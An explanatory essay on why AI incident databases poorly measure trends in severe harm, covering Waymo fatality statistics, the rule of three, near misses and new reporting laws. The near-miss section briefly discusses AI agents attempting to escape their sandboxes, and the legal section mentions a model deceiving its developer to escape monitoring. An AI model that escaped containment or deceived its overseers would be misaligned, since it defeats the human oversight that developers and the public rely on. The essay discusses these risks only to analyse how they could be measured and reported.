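An AI-assisted attack that shut down a hospital could do more harm than thousands of ordinary failures. Such events are too rare to give a reliable rate, so people often look for trends in severe harm in databases of AI incidents. The counts in these databases are rising. Stanford's AI Index 2026 reports 362 incidents in 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news stories, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which searches the news automatically, found more than 400 in January 2026 alone.

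The totals differ so much partly because the two databases define and group incidents differently. Editors of the AI Incident Database combine stories about the same event, and by October 2025 they had grouped about 5,300 reports into 1,200 incidents. The OECD's software can also combine separate events into one entry. *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), for example, covers injuries to test drivers, blocked traffic and a fatal collision across San Francisco and Dallas.

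Even with a fixed definition, three things determine the count:

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{share reported}$$

Greater use alone could explain the 55% rise from 2024 to 2025, and so could an increase from 10% to 15.5% in the share of incidents reported. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US reporting systems, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

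Slow reporting can also create a false decline. Self-driving car incidents entered the record an average of 170 days after they happened, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, so the most recent months usually look safer than they were.

### News reports compared with mandatory reports

The same study compared the news-based AI Incident Database with a better record, the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. These companies must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while California had as many as 22 collisions.

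The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. One series therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared is 0.015). Shifting the series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, did not produce a significant correlation either.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and recent trend of the counts. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

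$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This test slightly understates how well the news reports match the California record. In 54% of the months, the database had no incidents, which put those months in a phase that never occurred in the California record, so the two could not agree. In the remaining months, the phases matched about a third of the time, which is better than the roughly one-fifth expected by chance but still poor. The database also includes a few crashes outside California and some involving Teslas that a person was supervising.

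California counts every collision, however minor, while journalists ignore most minor ones but probably cover nearly every death involving a robotaxi. The news could therefore be a poor guide to collisions in general but a fairly complete list of the worst ones. We can't assume the same for chatbots, because the harm they cause is harder to trace.

Dividing the news-based count by California mileage gives a slope of −0.023 incidents per million miles per month between December 2020 and November 2024. The researchers call this a declining trend, but the p-value is 0.274. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, in either direction, about 27% of the time. The implied 95% interval runs from a monthly fall of about 0.065 to a monthly rise of about 0.02.

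They propose that panels of experts interpret such data, since the underlying risk can't be determined from the counts alone. In their worked example, the experts assume that a car rarely becomes less safe while it operates in the same places, because no company that wants to make money would let that happen. This assumption may be reasonable for deciding when to alert a regulator, but it can't help test the first-day claim, because it already includes most of that claim.

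### The rule of three

If a severe harm has never happened, we can still calculate how common it might be. Suppose each use has the same small probability p of causing it, and n uses have passed without one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np). Setting this to 5% gives

$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad np = \ln 20 \approx 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

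Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true probability were higher than 3/n, we would see a record with no harms less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound.

Kalra and Paddock used the exact version of this formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than people. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the answer is

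$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet, at 4 million miles a week, covers that distance in about 16 months.

The upper bound on the harm rate falls as a clean record gets longer, even if the system never changes. It is 3 in 10 million after 10 million clean tasks, and 3 in 100 million after 100 million. The decline shows only that we have learned more about a rate that may have been constant, although it looks just like rapid reliability growth when plotted against exposure.

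### Deaths in Waymo's first 271 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, calculates that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, but those miles included at least two fatal crashes, so it would need more than 275 million miles to show this.

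In January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car. A person in another car died. NBC Bay Area reported that it was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and that Waymo was not being blamed. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after colliding with a driverless Waymo car that was turning right. Waymo's federal report, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the severity as a fatality. By Waymo's account, the motorcyclist hit its car from behind, and another driver then struck the rider and fled.

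It is tempting to leave out deaths that were not Waymo's fault. But the human figure of 1.09 includes everyone who died on the roads, whoever caused the crash, so leaving them out on one side only would make the comparison unfair. If we count them, Waymo needs a longer record to show a rate below 1.09:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
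| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, which is lower than the human rate, but the upper bound is 2.3, about twice the human rate. There are still too few deaths to show by themselves whether the cars' death rate is lower than the human rate. This doesn't suggest that the cars are dangerous, and their low rate of injury crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths.

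A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, might also count, though it happened after the period these miles cover. A car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Including such cases also makes the comparison with people less exact, because one death can be counted several times. Six vehicles were struck in the San Francisco crash, and if each had belonged to a different fleet, all six fleets would have had the same death in their records.

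Showing a trend takes far more driving than showing that a rate is low. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. Detecting a large change takes somewhat less driving. If the death rate halved between two periods of equal mileage, the fall would only just be statistically clear with 24 deaths in the first period and 12 in the second. At the human rate, 24 deaths correspond to about 2.2 billion miles, so Waymo would need about 21 years to cover both periods at 4 million miles a week.

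### The same rule for AI agents

A developer needs about 30 million tasks without a certain kind of disaster to show with 95% confidence that its agent causes one less than once in 10 million tasks. This takes a month at a million tasks a day, but 20 months at 50,000 a day, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. Waymo similarly combines the miles driven by all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyze.

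The rule also assumes that someone would notice the disaster. If people recognize only a fraction d of the severe failures that happen, the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

and at d = 10% the developer needs 300 million tasks. A robotaxi company can usually assume that d is close to 1 for deaths at the scene of a crash. But an agent that leaks a hospital's password may cause no visible harm until a thief uses it months later.

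Past tasks must also resemble future ones, so 30 million tasks for honest customers are weak evidence about misuse.

### How one disaster can outweigh a falling rate

The few catastrophic agent failures that Pan and colleagues describe can add more to expected harm than all the ordinary failures combined, as is also true of nuclear accidents.

Suppose an agent runs the same number of tasks every year. Its ordinary failures cost $1,000 each, and in any year there is also a small chance of a failure that costs $1 billion:

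| | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cost of ordinary failures | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Chance of a disaster | 1% | 2% |
| Expected cost of a disaster | $10 million | $20 million |
| Total expected cost | $11 million | $20.5 million |

The failure rate has halved, but expected harm has nearly doubled. The company's records will probably show only the improvement, because the fifth year has a 98% chance of passing without a disaster. A disaster would do as much harm as 1,000 years of ordinary failures at the original rate.

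If the chance of a disaster fell from 1% to 0.5%, expected harm would halve, but the change would be just as hard to detect as an increase. Severe harm may therefore be falling even though nobody can prove it.

Counting incidents separately by severity avoids mixing disasters with trivial failures, but people have to agree on how severe each incident is. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa, was only 0.31. Several AI models agreed with the reviewers' final, joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, which is a low standard. Some of the disagreement probably came from incomplete news reports.

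Repair costs are easier to measure than a crash's severity but can overstate it. IIHS notes that a minor impact can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors, so a bump that would cost a private driver little to repair can exceed a dollar threshold for reporting.

### When near misses help

Because disasters are rare, engineers often study near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. If a fraction θ of near misses turn into disasters, then

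$$\text{disaster rate} = \text{near-miss rate} \times \theta$$

If θ is stable, an analyst could learn about the trend in disasters from hundreds of near misses instead of waiting for a few deaths. But θ is stable only if near misses and disasters have the same causes and whatever prevents a near miss from becoming a disaster stays equally effective.

When a Waymo car passes a stopped school bus, the near miss is useful evidence about severe harm, because the same mistake could have killed a child crossing the road. Minor collisions are less useful. In about 41% of the vehicle crashes that Waymo reported to the federal government, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. If Waymo eliminated these crashes, its collision rate would fall sharply, but its death rate might not change.

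The same applies to AI agents. An agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails has the same fault as one that succeeds, so failed attempts are worth counting. Wrong dates in a chatbot's answers are little evidence of whether it would help someone make a weapon. Even blocked escape attempts are a useful guide to successful escapes only while the barrier remains equally effective. If models get better at breaking out, attempts could become rarer while successful escapes become more common.

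Waymo has also used simulation to study deaths without waiting for them to occur. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it can't reveal a kind that only a robotaxi would cause.

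Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine industries and found that few are designed both to help people learn from near misses and other incidents and to hold companies responsible. They suggest that the two purposes could require separate systems.

### What the record needs and what the law requires

To measure a trend in severe harm, analysts need at least four facts that most incident records lack: the exposure, the system's version, a severity class that keeps the same meaning from year to year, and the date of each repair. Pan and colleagues recommend that agent logs include all four, along with the tools the agent used, its permissions and any action by a person.

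When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Several American states have since passed their own:

| Law | Status | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
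| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Main duties due to begin in December 2027 | 15 days, or 10 after a death |

Illinois's SB 315, a similar state law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026). The EU date for high-risk uses reflects a postponement agreed in May 2026, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028.

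California's law covers very few events. Developers must report a death or injury that results from theft of a model or loss of control over it. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a useful kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this greatly increases such a risk. Developers would probably not have to report a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, or a $25 million fraud.

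A California report has to include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to include how many tasks the model had run, which version was involved or when the developer fixed the fault. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that combines the reports and removes the companies' names, so outsiders will not be able to match incidents to a model's use. The first summaries could easily show no incidents or one, which would not be enough to establish a trend.

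The EU's rules for the most powerful models come closer to providing the four facts. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the rules agree to report when an incident began and ended, who was harmed, which model was involved, what caused it, how they responded, and any related near misses. These reports could give regulators three of the four facts, if developers state the exact model version and date their repairs. The reports leave out the fourth, exposure, which should be the easiest to supply, at least for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company already measures their use to bill customers.
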